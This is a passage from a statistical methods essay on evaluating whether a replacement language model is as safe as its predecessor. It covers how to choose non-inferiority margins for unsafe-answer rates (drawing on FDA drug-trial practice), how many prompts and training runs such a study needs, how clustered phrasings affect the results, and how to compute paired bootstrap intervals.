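The margin can't come from the results either. The example's interval runs from −0.3 to +1.9 pp, and B passes if the whole interval lies below the margin. Anyone who has seen the interval can therefore approve B by choosing 2 pp or reject it by choosing 1.5 pp. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each of its null results would have passed, but calls these numbers "exclusion bounds" and does not claim equivalence. In one replication the bound was 0.427 standard deviations, which the paper treats as too wide to support any conclusion. Reporting such bounds is honest when a study had no margin, but readers must still decide how large a difference is acceptable.

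Conventional effect sizes are another shortcut that can give a poor margin. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) uses listeners' ratings on a five-point scale to compare two systems that adjust sound. The paper defends its margin of 0.25 points as stricter than the common rule of half a standard deviation, which would have allowed 0.44. For unsafe answers, that rule gives an absurdly wide margin. At a rate of 6%, the standard deviation of a safe-or-unsafe label is √(0.06 × 0.94), or about 24 pp. Half of that is 12 pp, so B could give unsafe answers three times as often as A and still count as equivalent. Lakens recommends setting margins in raw units, which here are percentage points of unsafe answers.

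### Starting from harm in use

The most direct method is to count the additional unsafe answers that users would receive. Suppose a large service gets 10 million harmful requests a month. An increase of 2 pp would mean 200,000 more unsafe answers every month. If the people responsible would tolerate at most 20,000, the margin is

20,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.2 pp

Somebody has to justify the 20,000, and one way is to weigh costs against benefits. Lakens cites an estimate that people would pay $40 to $50 to avoid a day of eye irritation. A programme that costs $20 per person each year is then worthwhile only if it prevents at least half a day of irritation a year, so half a day is the smallest effect of interest. The owner of the large service could reason in the same way. If the new model saves $400,000 a month and each additional unsafe answer does $20 of damage on average, the savings equal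 the damage from 20,000 such answers.

The $20 cost of an unsafe answer is much harder to estimate than the value of a day without sore eyes. Most unsafe answers probably do no harm, but a few could do enormous damage, so any estimate of the average is mostly guesswork. The developer also receives the savings while other people suffer the damage, so balancing the two may be unfair even if the numbers are right. A range of plausible costs is more informative than a single figure. If the damage is between $10 and $100 per unsafe answer, the break-even margin ranges from 0.4 down to 0.04 pp, so a margin of 2 pp is too large.

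The method also assumes that the test requests are about as hard as the ones the service receives, since a harder test would exaggerate the increase.

A fixed number of tolerated answers can be far too lenient for a small service. If the service gets 100,000 harmful requests a month, a tolerance of 20,000 allows an increase of 20 percentage points. That could undo most of the benefit of safety training, so the developer needs a second limit that does not depend on the number of requests.

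### Starting from the protection that safety training provides

Drug regulators set such a limit when they approve a new drug on evidence that it is not much worse than an existing one. If the existing drug prevents deaths, researchers can't ethically give some patients a placebo, so they compare the two drugs instead. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on these trials, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), defines two margins. M1 is the entire effect that the existing drug is assumed to have over a placebo. A new drug that is worse than the existing one by M1 or more may have no effect. M2 is the largest clinically acceptable loss of effect, and it can't exceed M1.

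The FDA illustrates the method with reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials had shown that an older drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by 2.6 pp compared with a placebo, with a 95% interval starting at 2.1 pp. To be cautious, the FDA used 2.1 pp as M1. It decided that reteplase had to keep at least half of that benefit, which made M2 1.05 pp. The INJECT trial ruled out an increase in the death rate that large, and the FDA approved the drug.

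For a language model, safety training takes the place of the existing drug. Suppose model A gave unsafe answers to 30% of the 2,000 prompts before safety training and 6% after it. Training therefore lowered the rate by 24 pp, which is M1. If the developer wants B to keep 90% of that protection, M2 is a tenth of 24 pp, or 2.4 pp. The FDA's more cautious version starts from the lower end of the interval for M1. That interval is roughly 21.7 to 26.3 pp with 2,000 prompts, without allowing for pairing or clustering, so M2 falls to 2.2 pp.

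The choice of 90% is a judgement, and the developer can't simply copy a fraction from medicine. In large heart trials, the FDA usually asks new drugs to preserve half of the effect, partly because a stricter rule would require an impractical number of patients. Preserving half of the 24 pp effect here would let B's unsafe rate rise from 6% to 18%. Evaluators can add prompts more easily than trials can add patients, so they have less reason to accept such a wide margin. The FDA also advises stricter margins when failure is irreversible, and allows wider ones when the new drug has other advantages, such as fewer serious side effects. Those advantages benefit the patient, whereas model B's lower running cost mainly benefits the developer, so it is a weaker reason to accept more unsafe answers.

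A developer who has kept the checkpoint from before safety training can run it on the same prompts and measure M1 directly. Drug researchers usually can't do the equivalent in a non-inferiority trial, because it usually has no placebo group. They must assume that the old drug works as well as it did in earlier trials, and if it doesn't, two useless drugs can look equally good. If the earlier checkpoint is unsafe on only 7% of the prompts, M1 is 1 pp, and a model with no safety training would pass a margin of 2.4 pp. Those prompts are too easy to show what the training does. Outside evaluators often have no access to the earlier checkpoint and have to rely on the developer's figures.

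The FDA says its guidance gives no recommendations on using these trials to evaluate a drug's safety, but a draft guideline from its European counterpart, the EMA, covers the non-inferiority of risk profiles. The FDA's exclusion matters less for AI models because refusing harmful requests is the intended effect of safety training. That makes refusal closer to what the FDA calls effectiveness than to drug safety, which usually concerns side effects.

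The two methods can give very different margins. For the large service, counting harm gives 0.2 pp and preserving protection gives 2.2 pp. The smaller margin should apply, because a replacement ought to satisfy both conditions, but it requires a much larger test. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates that the number of test items rises with the inverse square of the margin. On one benchmark, showing that a compressed model is as accurate as the original takes 962 items at 3 pp, 2,164 at 2 pp and 8,656 at 1 pp. By the same rule, a margin of 0.2 pp takes 121 times as many prompts as one of 2.2 pp. If the owner of the large service can't run that many, the right conclusion is that the study cannot show that the model meets the margin. The owner can still add other protection, such as a filter on the answers, and test the model and the filter together.

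### Asking the people who decide

Both calculations depend on a judgement about how many unsafe answers to tolerate or what share of protection to keep. The developer can also ask for that judgement directly. Psychologists use a related technique, the anchor-based method. Lakens and a colleague gave people a questionnaire about their mood twice, several days apart, and the second time also asked whether their mood had changed. Among people who reported "a little" change, scores had changed by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale. A researcher who wants an improvement people notice could therefore set the smallest effect of interest at 0.3 points.

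If the current model responds unsafely to 6% of harmful requests, the evaluator can ask each decision maker separately, before the test, how high the new model's rate would have to be for them to reject it. If one answers 7% and another 10%, they probably have different harms in mind, and it is better to learn this before the results arrive. The group should include somebody who gains nothing from the new model's launch, since a developer who wants it approved will prefer a wide margin.

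In the running example, assume that the developer has the small service with 100,000 harmful requests a month. Its abuse team can follow up at most 2,000 additional unsafe answers, which gives 2,000/100,000, or 2 pp. That is slightly below the 2.2 pp from the second method. The developer could write:

> The margin for the primary estimand is an increase of 2 percentage points. The heads of product and safety and one outside adviser agreed on it before the evaluator sent any prompts to B. At 100,000 harmful requests a month, that increase means 2,000 more unsafe answers, the most the abuse team can follow up. The margin also preserves at least 90% of the protection from A's safety training. If monthly harmful requests exceed 150,000, the group will set a new margin.

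A reader can dispute any of these reasons. For instance, following up an unsafe answer does not undo the harm, so someone might argue that the abuse team's capacity is the wrong standard. The date when the developer chose 2 pp matters as much as the reasons for choosing it. The interval's upper end is 1.9 pp, just below 2 pp, so readers would have little reason to trust the choice if the developer had made it after seeing the results.

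### Absolute and relative margins

A fixed margin in percentage points allows a larger relative increase when the starting rate is lower. This table compares the developer's margin of 2 percentage points with a relative margin that allows the unsafe rate to rise by a third.

| A's unsafe rate | B's limit with a margin of 2 pp | B's limit with a margin of one third |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32% | 40% |
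| 6% | 8% | 8% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.67% |

An increase of 2 pp is small when the unsafe-answer rate is 30%, but at 0.5% it multiplies the number of unsafe answers by five, and a developer would be unlikely to consider the two models equally safe. The relative margin is too permissive at high rates. At 30% it would allow an increase of 10 pp, or 100,000 more unsafe answers per million harmful requests.

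A relative margin works better when the evaluator cannot predict the starting rate, or when the rate varies a lot between sets of prompts. The FDA faced this problem with heart attack drugs. As general care improved, fewer patients died even without clot-dissolving drugs, so the drugs could prevent fewer deaths and the 2.1 pp from the streptokinase trials was no longer a safe assumption. For a later drug, tenecteplase, the FDA therefore used ratios. The existing drug, alteplase, cut the risk of death to at most 0.78 times the risk on placebo. To preserve half of that reduction, the risk on tenecteplase could be at most 0.89 times the risk on placebo, which is 0.89/0.78, or 1.14, times the risk on alteplase. The trial's upper limit for the ratio of tenecteplase to alteplase was 1.104, so tenecteplase passed.

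In the model example, the same conversion turns a margin of 2.4 pp on a rate of 6% into a ratio of 1.4, since it allows a rate of 8.4%. If a harder set of prompts doubled the rates both before and after safety training, 2.4 pp would preserve 95% of the protection instead of 90%, while the ratio of 1.4 would still preserve 90%. An absolute margin is better when the developer knows how many harmful requests the service gets. The developer knows this for A and B, and 2 pp fits the primary estimand, which is also a difference. A developer who worries about both problems can require B to meet both an absolute and a relative margin.

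### Harms of different severity

A single margin for all requests gives an unsafe answer about insults the same weight as one about weapons. Suppose that 5% of the test prompts ask for help with weapons, and that A is unsafe on 0.5% of these and B on 20.5%. If the two models match everywhere else, B's overall unsafe rate is only 1 pp higher than A's (5% of 20 pp). B would pass a margin of 2 pp even if the estimate were perfectly precise.

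The developer therefore needs a separate margin for any harm that is much more serious than the rest. The FDA similarly advises being stricter about irreversible outcomes. For weapons, the developer might accept an increase of no more than 0.1 pp. The study may not be able to test a margin that small, but the developer can at least avoid presenting the overall result as evidence about weapons.

Usefulness needs its own margin too, and good results on it are weak evidence of safety. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this on quantized models, which store their weights with less precision to save memory. In nine of the 51 combinations of model and storage format, the quality of ordinary answers improved or fell by no more than 2 pp, while the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by at least 10 pp. In the worst case, a version of Llama 3.2 1B scored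 8.5 pp higher on a standard measure of text quality, but its refusal rate on harmful requests was 68 pp lower.

### What recent studies chose

Kadadekar's study uses bands of 2 pp and 10 pp but sets no formal equivalence margin. Kadadekar calls such bands "practical deployment tolerances", gives no reason for them based on consequences, and advises readers who need a formal equivalence statement to run a separate test. The 10 pp cutoff is good enough for picking out severe failures, and most of the nine cases are well past it. The discussion puts the nearest case 2.27 pp beyond the cutoff, but the results table includes a tenth, borderline case with a drop of 11.36 pp, which is 1.36 pp beyond. A margin of 10 pp would be far too wide for approving a replacement, since it would let model B be unsafe on almost 16% of harmful requests.

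Gringras registered a margin of 2 percentage points in either direction before testing scaffolds. Registering a margin in advance is still unusual in related work. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original and found that none had stated a numerical margin in advance. The claims were about accuracy rather than safety, and Singh assessed the evidence offered for them, not whether they were true.

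An equivalence margin should be smaller than the smallest effect that matters. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of reasoning, tests for equivalence within 5 percentage points but also treats a preference effect of 5 points or more as meaningful. The paper acknowledges that its equivalence result is therefore compatible with an effect at that threshold, and relies more on another result, a difference of 0.9 percentage points.

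Gringras uses 2 pp as a margin for safety, Singh uses it in calculations about accuracy, and Kadadekar uses it as a cutoff for text quality. These outcomes have different consequences, and there is no obvious reason why the same number should suit all three. If evaluators start to choose 2 pp because others did, it will become another conventional effect size.

### The objection that margins are arbitrary

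EFSPI, a federation of pharmaceutical industry statisticians, raised this objection to the FDA's 2010 draft guidance, complaining that M2 required a "subjective" and often poorly understood decision. It proposed requiring companies to meet only M1, which comes from data. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that the FDA's final version did not redefine M2.

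EFSPI was right that M2 involves judgement, but dropping it would be a poor solution for language models. With M1 alone, B would only have to be better than a model without safety training, and an unsafe rate of 25% could pass. Avoiding margins altogether doesn't remove the judgement either, because anyone who approves or rejects B has implicitly decided how large a difference is acceptable. If a developer relies on a non-significant result, the number of prompts determines that difference. A stated margin also makes the claim testable, whereas no result can disprove a claim that B is "about as safe" as A.

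The objection is partly right, because the reasons in the example support a margin of around 2 pp but cannot show that 2.0 is right and 1.8 is wrong. The FDA allows for this by being somewhat flexible about M2, though it is much stricter about M1. If the target was to keep 50% of the old drug's effect, a drug shown to keep 48% may be acceptable. An evaluator can publish the interval next to the margin so that readers can apply their own margin, and should say when a slightly different one would reverse the verdict. For example, B's upper limit is 1.9 pp, so a margin of 1.8 pp would reverse its verdict.

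### Small losses that add up

A more serious problem arises when a developer replaces models repeatedly. Suppose that each new model is truly 1.5 pp worse than the one before, and that each passes a margin of 2 pp against its predecessor in a large enough study. After five replacements, the unsafe rate has more than doubled, from 6.0% to 13.5%, even though every comparison correctly found the new model to be within the margin. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* similarly notes that its own bounds do not limit the slow accumulation of small effects when a pipeline runs repeatedly.

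The developer can prevent this by comparing every new model with the same reference model. If A remains the reference, the first replacement is 1.5 pp worse and can pass, but the second is 3.0 pp worse and exceeds the 2 pp margin. The FDA requires the comparison drug to have a well-defined effect, which is a reason to choose A, because the developer has measured A's protection by comparing it with a checkpoint without safety training. The developer could instead divide the 2 pp among the five planned replacements, but each study would then have a margin of 0.4 pp and need about 25 times as many prompts.

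To keep A as the fixed reference, the developer has to preserve its weights and settings, because evaluators will eventually need A's answers to new prompts. If the judge has changed, the new judge has to relabel A's old answers before evaluators can reuse them. When the developer has to retire A as the reference, it should choose a replacement shown to be at least as safe. Choosing one shown only to be within the margin would let small losses in safety accumulate again.

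## How many prompts and training runs the study needs

With the margin set at 2 pp, the evaluator can calculate how many prompts it takes to show that B stays within it. B passes if the whole 95% interval for the difference lies below 2 pp. If the study is too small, the interval will often extend past 2 pp even when the two models are equally safe.

### From the margin to a number of prompts

The calculation starts from the chance of approving B in two cases. When B is exactly 2 pp worse than A, the 95% interval fixes this chance at 2.5%. When the true difference is zero, the chance is called the power, and the developer wants it to be 90%.

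The upper end of the interval lies 1.96 standard errors above the estimate. For it to fall below the margin in 90% of studies, the margin has to be a further 1.28 standard errors away, or 3.24 in all. If σ² is the variance of the prompt-by-prompt differences and M is the margin, the standard error is √(σ²/n), and solving for the number of prompts gives

n = (z_error + z_power)² × σ² / M²

where the two z values are 1.96 and 1.28.

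Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, derive the variance for comparisons between a model and its quantized copy, and the same reasoning works for unsafe answers. The squared difference is 1 on a discordant pair and 0 everywhere else, so its average is d, the share of discordant pairs. Subtracting the square of the true mean difference δ gives

σ² = d − δ²

When the models are close, the last term hardly matters. For a difference of 0.8 pp it is 0.000064, compared with a d of 0.068 in the example. Zhuang and colleagues leave it out, which makes the answer slightly too large. With a discordance of 6.8% and a true difference of zero,

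n = (1.960 + 1.282)² × 0.068 / 0.02² ≈ 1,790 independent prompts

The owner of the large service, who needs a margin of 0.2 pp, would have to use about 179,000.

These figures apply when B is exactly as safe as A. If the developer expects B to be somewhat worse, M in the formula becomes the margin minus the expected difference. An expected difference of +0.5 pp raises the required number of prompts to about 3,180, and one of +1 pp raises it to about 7,150. If B is truly 2 pp worse, adding prompts won't help, because the study is designed to reject such a model 97.5% of the time.

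The same formula run backwards gives the minimum detectable effect of a study whose size is already fixed:

minimum detectable effect = (z_error + z_power) × √(σ²/n)

A two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power when the true difference is 2.80 standard errors, the sum of the z values 1.96 and 0.84. A smaller true difference can still produce a significant result, but with less than 80% probability.

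### Estimating the discordance in advance

The evaluator has to choose the number of prompts before knowing how often A and B will disagree. The 6.8% disagreement rate in the calculation could come from a pilot on other requests or from an earlier comparison of similar models. Without either, the evaluator can use an upper limit. Two models that each fail on 6% of prompts can disagree on at most 12%, and a disagreement rate of 12% requires about 3,150 prompts.

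The number can also be much lower. If B were a compressed copy of A and disagreed with it on 2% of prompts, about 530 prompts would be enough. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, likewise treats the minimum detectable effect as a property of each comparison rather than of the benchmark. In some of its comparisons, the systems disagreed on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions. A gain of 3.0 points in one of these was stronger evidence than a gain of 3.5 points, on the same number of questions, between systems that disagreed more often.

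An evaluator who assumes a discordance should check it afterwards, which requires keeping the result for every prompt. Zhuang and colleagues did not keep these results. They compared four models with their quantized copies on 500 questions from each of four benchmarks, and the largest of the 16 differences was 3.2 percentage points. At an assumed discordance of 10%, the minimum detectable effect is 4.0 points, which is larger than any of the differences. At 5%, the minimum is 2.8 points, and the largest difference exceeds it. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which discordance is right.

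### Phrasings of the same request

The formula counts independent prompts, but eight phrasings of one request are not independent. Let ρ be the correlation between the differences on two phrasings of the same request, and m the number of phrasings. The design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance, is then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Each phrasing counts as a new prompt if ρ is 0, and all eight together count as one if ρ is 1. With a correlation of 0.10, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.10, or 1.7, so the developer needs 1.7 × 1,790, or about 3,040 prompts (380 requests in 8 phrasings each). The 2,000 prompts in the example are equivalent to about 1,180 independent ones, so an equally safe B would pass about 75% of the time, not 90%.

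This table shows other ways to reach 90% power with the same correlation.

| Phrasings per request | Requests needed | Prompts in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,790 | 1,790 |
| 4 | 580 | 2,320 |
| 8 | 380 | 3,040 |
| 20 | 260 | 5,200 |
| 50 | 210 | 10,500 |

Each additional phrasing reduces the number of requests the evaluator has to write, but by less than the one before. With fewer than about 180 requests, no number of phrasings would be enough.

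A correlation of 0.10 may be too low. Miller calculated standard errors for MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics questions that each appear in ten languages. Treating each question's ten versions as a cluster made the standard error 1.88 times as large. The design effect was therefore 3.5, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 independent ones, and the correlation was about 0.28. With that correlation, the developer would need about 660 requests in 8 phrasings. However, Miller's figure is for a single model's score. The correlation may be lower for the difference between two models, because pairing removes some of the difficulty that the phrasings share. The evaluator should therefore estimate ρ from paired differences in a pilot.

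### More answers or more requests

The evaluator could also ask each model the same prompt several times and average the results. This reduces only the part of the variance that comes from the randomness of the answers. Miller's formula separates the two parts. If each model gives K answers per prompt,

σ² = V + (S_A + S_B)/K

where V is the variance of the true differences between prompts, and S_A and S_B are the average variances of the two models' answers to a given prompt. As K grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and V stays the same. In Miller's example with 198 questions, ten answers per question instead of one lower the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 pp. Even with unlimited answers it would be 6.6 pp, so almost all of the possible gain comes from the first ten.

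Suppose that half of the 0.068 in the running example comes from randomness in the models' answers. Ignoring clustering, collecting four answers per prompt would lower the number of prompts from 1,790 to about 1,120, but each model would have to give about 4,500 answers instead of 1,790. For a fixed total number of answers, new independent prompts are always at least as good as repeated ones. Repetition makes sense when answers are easy to collect and prompts are hard to produce, for example because only a specialist can write a realistic request about weapons.

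Sampling several answers per prompt also makes sense when the evaluator wants to know which prompts a model fails on. Larsen found that using a single answer per prompt misclassified 7.6% of prompts. This matters less for the average unsafe rate, because one answer per prompt still gives an unbiased estimate.

Repeating a task adds the least information when its results hardly vary. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) compares ways of giving feedback to models that edit computer code. The experiment ran 36 tasks 13 times each, and the original power calculation had treated every pair of results as independent. The design effect was actually between 2.4 and 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. At 12.4, 13 repetitions give about as much information as one. The paper concludes that adding tasks would have raised the power, but adding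 repetitions would not.

### Sample sizes on public leaderboards

Many published rankings use too few questions to reliably detect gaps as small as those they report. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) examined two sets of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. For each pair of models, he calculated N\*, the number of questions needed to detect a gap as large as the observed one with 80% power. He called a pair unresolved if the benchmark had fewer than N\* questions. Of 40 comparisons among five models on four tasks, 11 were unresolved. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with 12,032 questions, four of the nine pairs of adjacent models in the top ten were also unresolved.

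The number of unresolved pairs on MMLU-Pro rose to six of nine when Kotawala treated the benchmark's 14 subjects as clusters. The models in fourth and fifth place were 6.6 pp apart. Detecting that gap would have taken 432 independent questions, but with clustering it would have taken 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. The correlation within subjects was only 0.036, but subjects have about 859 questions on average, so the design effect was 31.5. Other definitions of a cluster gave between five and nine unresolved pairs, which is a good reason to choose the clusters before seeing the results.

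Kotawala summarises each comparison with a resolution ratio, q = N/N\*, where N is the actual number of questions. For a single pair, this ratio contains no evidence beyond the p-value. If T is the observed difference divided by its standard error, then

q = (T/2.80)²

and the p-value depends on the same T. For A and B, without clustering, T is 1.37, so q is 0.24 and N\* is about 8,300 prompts. That is another way of saying that p is 0.17. Kotawala states this equivalence himself and values the ratio mainly because it is easier to interpret and to combine with corrections for clustering or for many comparisons.

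The ratio q sets a stricter standard than the usual test, since it reaches 1 only when p is about 0.005. On the benchmark HellaSwag, two models differed by 0.46 pp with a p-value of 0.049, but q was only about one half. An unresolved gap may therefore be statistically significant.

N\* is the wrong number for the developer to plan with because it depends on the observed gap. If the observed gap between A and B had been 0.1 pp, N\* would have been more than 500,000 prompts. The developer doesn't need to detect a gap that small, and a margin of 2 pp would still require about 1,790 independent prompts.

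Kotawala also warns of a mistake that halves the calculated sample size. Suppose two models score 65% and 60% and their results have a correlation of 0.30. The correct number of shared questions is 1,028. Kotawala reports that three of five common formulas and calculators return 736 questions per model for separate samples. A user who multiplies this by 1 − 0.30 to allow for pairing gets 515. This is too low because 736 reflects the variance of only one model's score, while the difference contains the variance of both. An evaluator can catch the error by checking that the result is close to 70% of 1,470, the approximate number of questions each model would need with separate samples. Kotawala does not claim that published evaluations have made this mistake.

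### A comparison that could not succeed

In small studies, the evaluator can count the discordant pairs directly. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) tested software that either accepts a language model's answer or replaces it with a new one. Each version of the software ran on 60 mathematics problems and 60 tasks in a simulated house.

If the software makes no difference, each discordant pair is equally likely to favour either side. Five pairs that all favour the software give a two-sided p-value of 0.0625, which isn't significant, and six give 0.031, so a significant result requires a net change on at least six of the 60 tasks, or 10 pp. Sethi calculates that a true improvement of 5 pp would reach that number only 7.9% of the time. The study would have needed 157 tasks for 80% power at 5 pp.

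A second limit made it impossible for the mathematics part of the study to show a significant improvement. Without the software, the model answered only four of the 60 problems incorrectly. Even if the software had corrected all four, the p-value would have been 0.125. Sethi noticed this only after running the experiment, and recommends counting the errors first and redesigning the study if there are too few.

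A developer who tests a safety filter faces the same limit. At B's unsafe rate of 6.8%, 60 prompts would produce about four unsafe answers, so even blocking all of them would not be a statistically significant improvement.

### How many training runs a claim about architectures needs

The sample sizes so far are for comparing checkpoints A and B. For a claim about mixture-of-experts and dense models in general, the number of training runs limits the precision, however many prompts the evaluator uses.

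If the unsafe rate varies between runs with a standard deviation s, and the developer trains r models of each architecture, the 95% interval for the difference between architectures extends in each direction by

half-width = t × s × √(2/r)

The value t replaces 1.96 because s is estimated from a few runs. With three runs per architecture, t is 2.78. This table assumes that s is 1.5 pp and that the number of prompts is unlimited.

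| Runs per architecture | 95% half-width |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 pp |
| 3 | 3.4 pp |
| 6 | 1.9 pp |
| 13 | 1.2 pp |

With three training runs of each architecture, the interval would extend past the 2 pp margin even if the observed difference were zero. With six, the new architecture would pass only if the observed difference were almost exactly zero or in its favour. If the two architectures are equally safe, about 13 runs of each would give a 90% chance of showing that they differ by less than the margin.

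The few available measurements suggest that 1.5 pp may be too low. Chang and colleagues trained 150 models and measured how often each failed to refuse jailbreak prompts. Repeating the initial training (pretraining) on the same data changed this rate with a standard deviation of 2.7 pp, and repeating the later safety training added variation with a standard deviation of 2.1 pp. Combined, these give a standard deviation of about 3.4 pp for a single model around the average for its data. Randomness in the answers contributed only 0.15 pp, because each model answered each of more than 3,000 prompts 20 times. When Chang and colleagues compared two sets of training data using one model for each, the difference had the opposite sign from the one found with the full set of models 23.4% of the time.

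Fraser and colleagues found a gap of up to 9 pp between seeds across five runs, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 4 pp. Both studies used small models that failed far more often than A and B, so the variation in percentage points could well be smaller at an unsafe rate of 6%. But if the standard deviation were 3.4 pp, six runs of each architecture would still leave a half-width of about 4.4 pp.

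The developer can measure the variation between training runs by training the same recipe several times before comparing it with anything else. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed only the random seed and found that this variation was about twice as large as the sampling variation that evaluators usually report. The study measured benchmark accuracy, not safety.

Repeating only the safety training takes less compute than repeating pretraining as well, but it reduces the standard error less. Chang and colleagues estimate a standard error of 2.9 pp from one pretraining run with four versions of the safety training, and 2.4 pp from two pretraining runs with one version each. Reaching 1 pp would take 12 pretraining runs with one version each, and with fewer than eight pretraining runs, no amount of repeated safety training would be enough. They cite a project in which each pretraining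 run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours on an A100, a processor used for AI training. At that rate, 13 runs of each of two architectures would take 390,000 hours.

Pairing training runs by seed probably can't reduce the number of runs needed the way pairing prompts reduces the number of prompts. When Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run with the same seed, the new models shared only slightly more failed prompts with the original than models trained with a different seed did. Sharing only the order of the training data made no detectable difference. Two architectures trained with the same seed would therefore have little random variation in common for a paired analysis to remove.

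### When the affordable study is too small

A developer who can't use 380 requests or do 13 training runs can plan for a precise estimate instead of a pass-or-fail decision. The evaluator then chooses the number of prompts that gives the desired interval width. Under the example's assumptions, 2,000 prompts give a half-width of about 1.5 pp once clustering is included, and 555 requests in 8 phrasings would give 1 pp. The report presents the estimate with its interval and does not claim that B passed or failed. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback* treats its weaker comparisons this way. For one model, a change in wording appeared to improve results by 27.6 points, but the minimum detectable effect was 34.9 points, so the paper reports the figure as an estimate and not as a finding.

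Narrowing the claim is often better than accepting a wide interval. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has 322 test items in one of its main sets, or about 26 per language. With 26 items, two systems that disagree on a quarter of them would have to be 34 points apart for a test at the paper's strict 1% threshold to detect the gap reliably. *PolyRoute* therefore does not rank systems within a language. Similarly, a developer with only one training run of each architecture can still compare checkpoints A and B, provided the claim is limited to those checkpoints.

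Adding prompts after a disappointing result is no remedy, because it raises the error rate unless the plan allowed for it.

Some questions are better left untested with the available data. The developer's stricter margin for weapons was 0.1 pp. Even if A and B disagreed on only 1% of weapons prompts, the evaluator would need about 105,000 of them to show that B meets that margin, and the test set contains 100. A non-inferiority test on those 100 would almost certainly fail to show that B meets the margin, whether or not it does. The evaluator can still read the unsafe answers and report what the models disclosed.

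## Computing the bootstrap interval

The sample-size calculations assumed that phrasings of one request correlate at 0.10 and that estimates follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution around the true difference. Once the results are in, the evaluator can drop both assumptions and estimate the uncertainty with the bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1979. The bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the requests already tested and measures how much the difference between A and B varies across them. This substitutes for repeating the study many times with new requests, which would cost too much.

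### One resample by hand

For A and B, the evaluator takes these steps:

1. List the 250 requests with both models' labels on all 8 phrasings.
2. Draw 250 requests at random from the list, with replacement. Some come up twice or more, and about 92 don't come up at all.
3. For each request drawn, take all 8 phrasings and both models' labels. A request drawn twice counts twice.
4. Calculate B's unsafe rate minus A's in this new set of 2,000 prompts.
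5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 10,000 differences, and sort them. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile, which is roughly from the 250th smallest to the 250th largest.

A study with five requests is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the number of unsafe answers from B minus the number from A, over the 8 phrasings of each request, is +2, 0, −1, 0 and +3 for requests 1 to 5. The total is 4 in 40 prompts, so the observed difference is 10 pp. If a bootstrap draw gives requests 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5, the total is 2 + 2 − 1 + 0 + 3 = 6, and the resampled difference is 15 pp. Another draw might give requests 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, with a difference of −2.5 pp. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely draws, few enough that we can compute the percentiles exactly, and they give an interval of −5 to +27.5 pp.

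### Single prompts or whole requests

An evaluator who draws 2,000 single prompts in step 2 ignores the clustering of phrasings, so the interval is too narrow.

| What the evaluator draws | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompts | 0.58 pp | −0.3 to +1.9 pp |
| Whole requests | 0.76 pp | −0.7 to +2.3 pp |

Both intervals are normal approximations to bootstrap intervals, because the example doesn't give results for individual requests. They use the correlation of 0.10 from the sample-size calculation. The estimate is +0.8 pp in both rows, but the upper end is just below the 2 pp margin in the first row and above it in the second.

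*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) likewise resamples test items together with all their altered versions, to avoid intervals that are too narrow. The choice of unit should not change the quantity being estimated, and *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) explicitly keeps the same weights whichever unit it resamples. In the estimand for A and B, every request counts equally, so if some requests had 12 phrasings and others 4, the evaluator would have to average within each request first, both in the original data and in every resample.

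The effect of clustering varies a lot between studies. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas written by language models, has 200 groups of six related comparisons. Resampling groups instead of single comparisons made the intervals 11% to 27% wider, but the ranking of the models stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) resampled the 57 subjects of MMLU, one of several benchmarks in a combined score, and the standard error for the top-ranked model rose by only 3%.

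In Kotawala's comparison on MMLU-Pro, accounting for clustering raised the number of unresolved pairs from four to six of nine. To check how much that count depended on the particular subjects, he resampled the 14 subjects 1,000 times. He found five unresolved pairs in 45% of the resamples and six in 55%. The count almost never fell back to four, so the effect of clustering looks real, though its exact size is uncertain.

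### Keeping both models' answers together

Each resample has to use the same requests for both models. *MisleadQA* (2026), which tests six models on questions with misleading context, draws from 489 groups of questions and uses each draw for all six models. Drawing separate requests for A and B loses the benefit of pairing.

In the running example, drawing single prompts separately for each model would give a standard error of 0.77 pp and an interval of −0.7 to +2.3 pp. This matches the correct interval only by coincidence, because drawing separately for each model makes the interval too wide and drawing single prompts instead of whole requests makes it too narrow. Drawing whole requests, but still separately for each model, would give an interval of about −1.8 to +3.4 pp if each model's own results correlated at 0.28 between phrasings, as in Miller's mathematics questions.

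Readers often check whether two models' separate intervals overlap, but this is a poor test of the difference between them. Ignoring clustering, the interval for A's unsafe rate is 5.0% to 7.0% and the interval for B's is 5.7% to 7.9%. These would separate only if B's rate were about 2.1 pp above A's, while the paired interval for the difference already excludes zero at about 1.1 pp. A reader who relies on overlap would dismiss every observed increase between 1.1 and 2.1 pp, which favours an unsafe replacement. The evaluator should compute and publish the interval for the difference itself.

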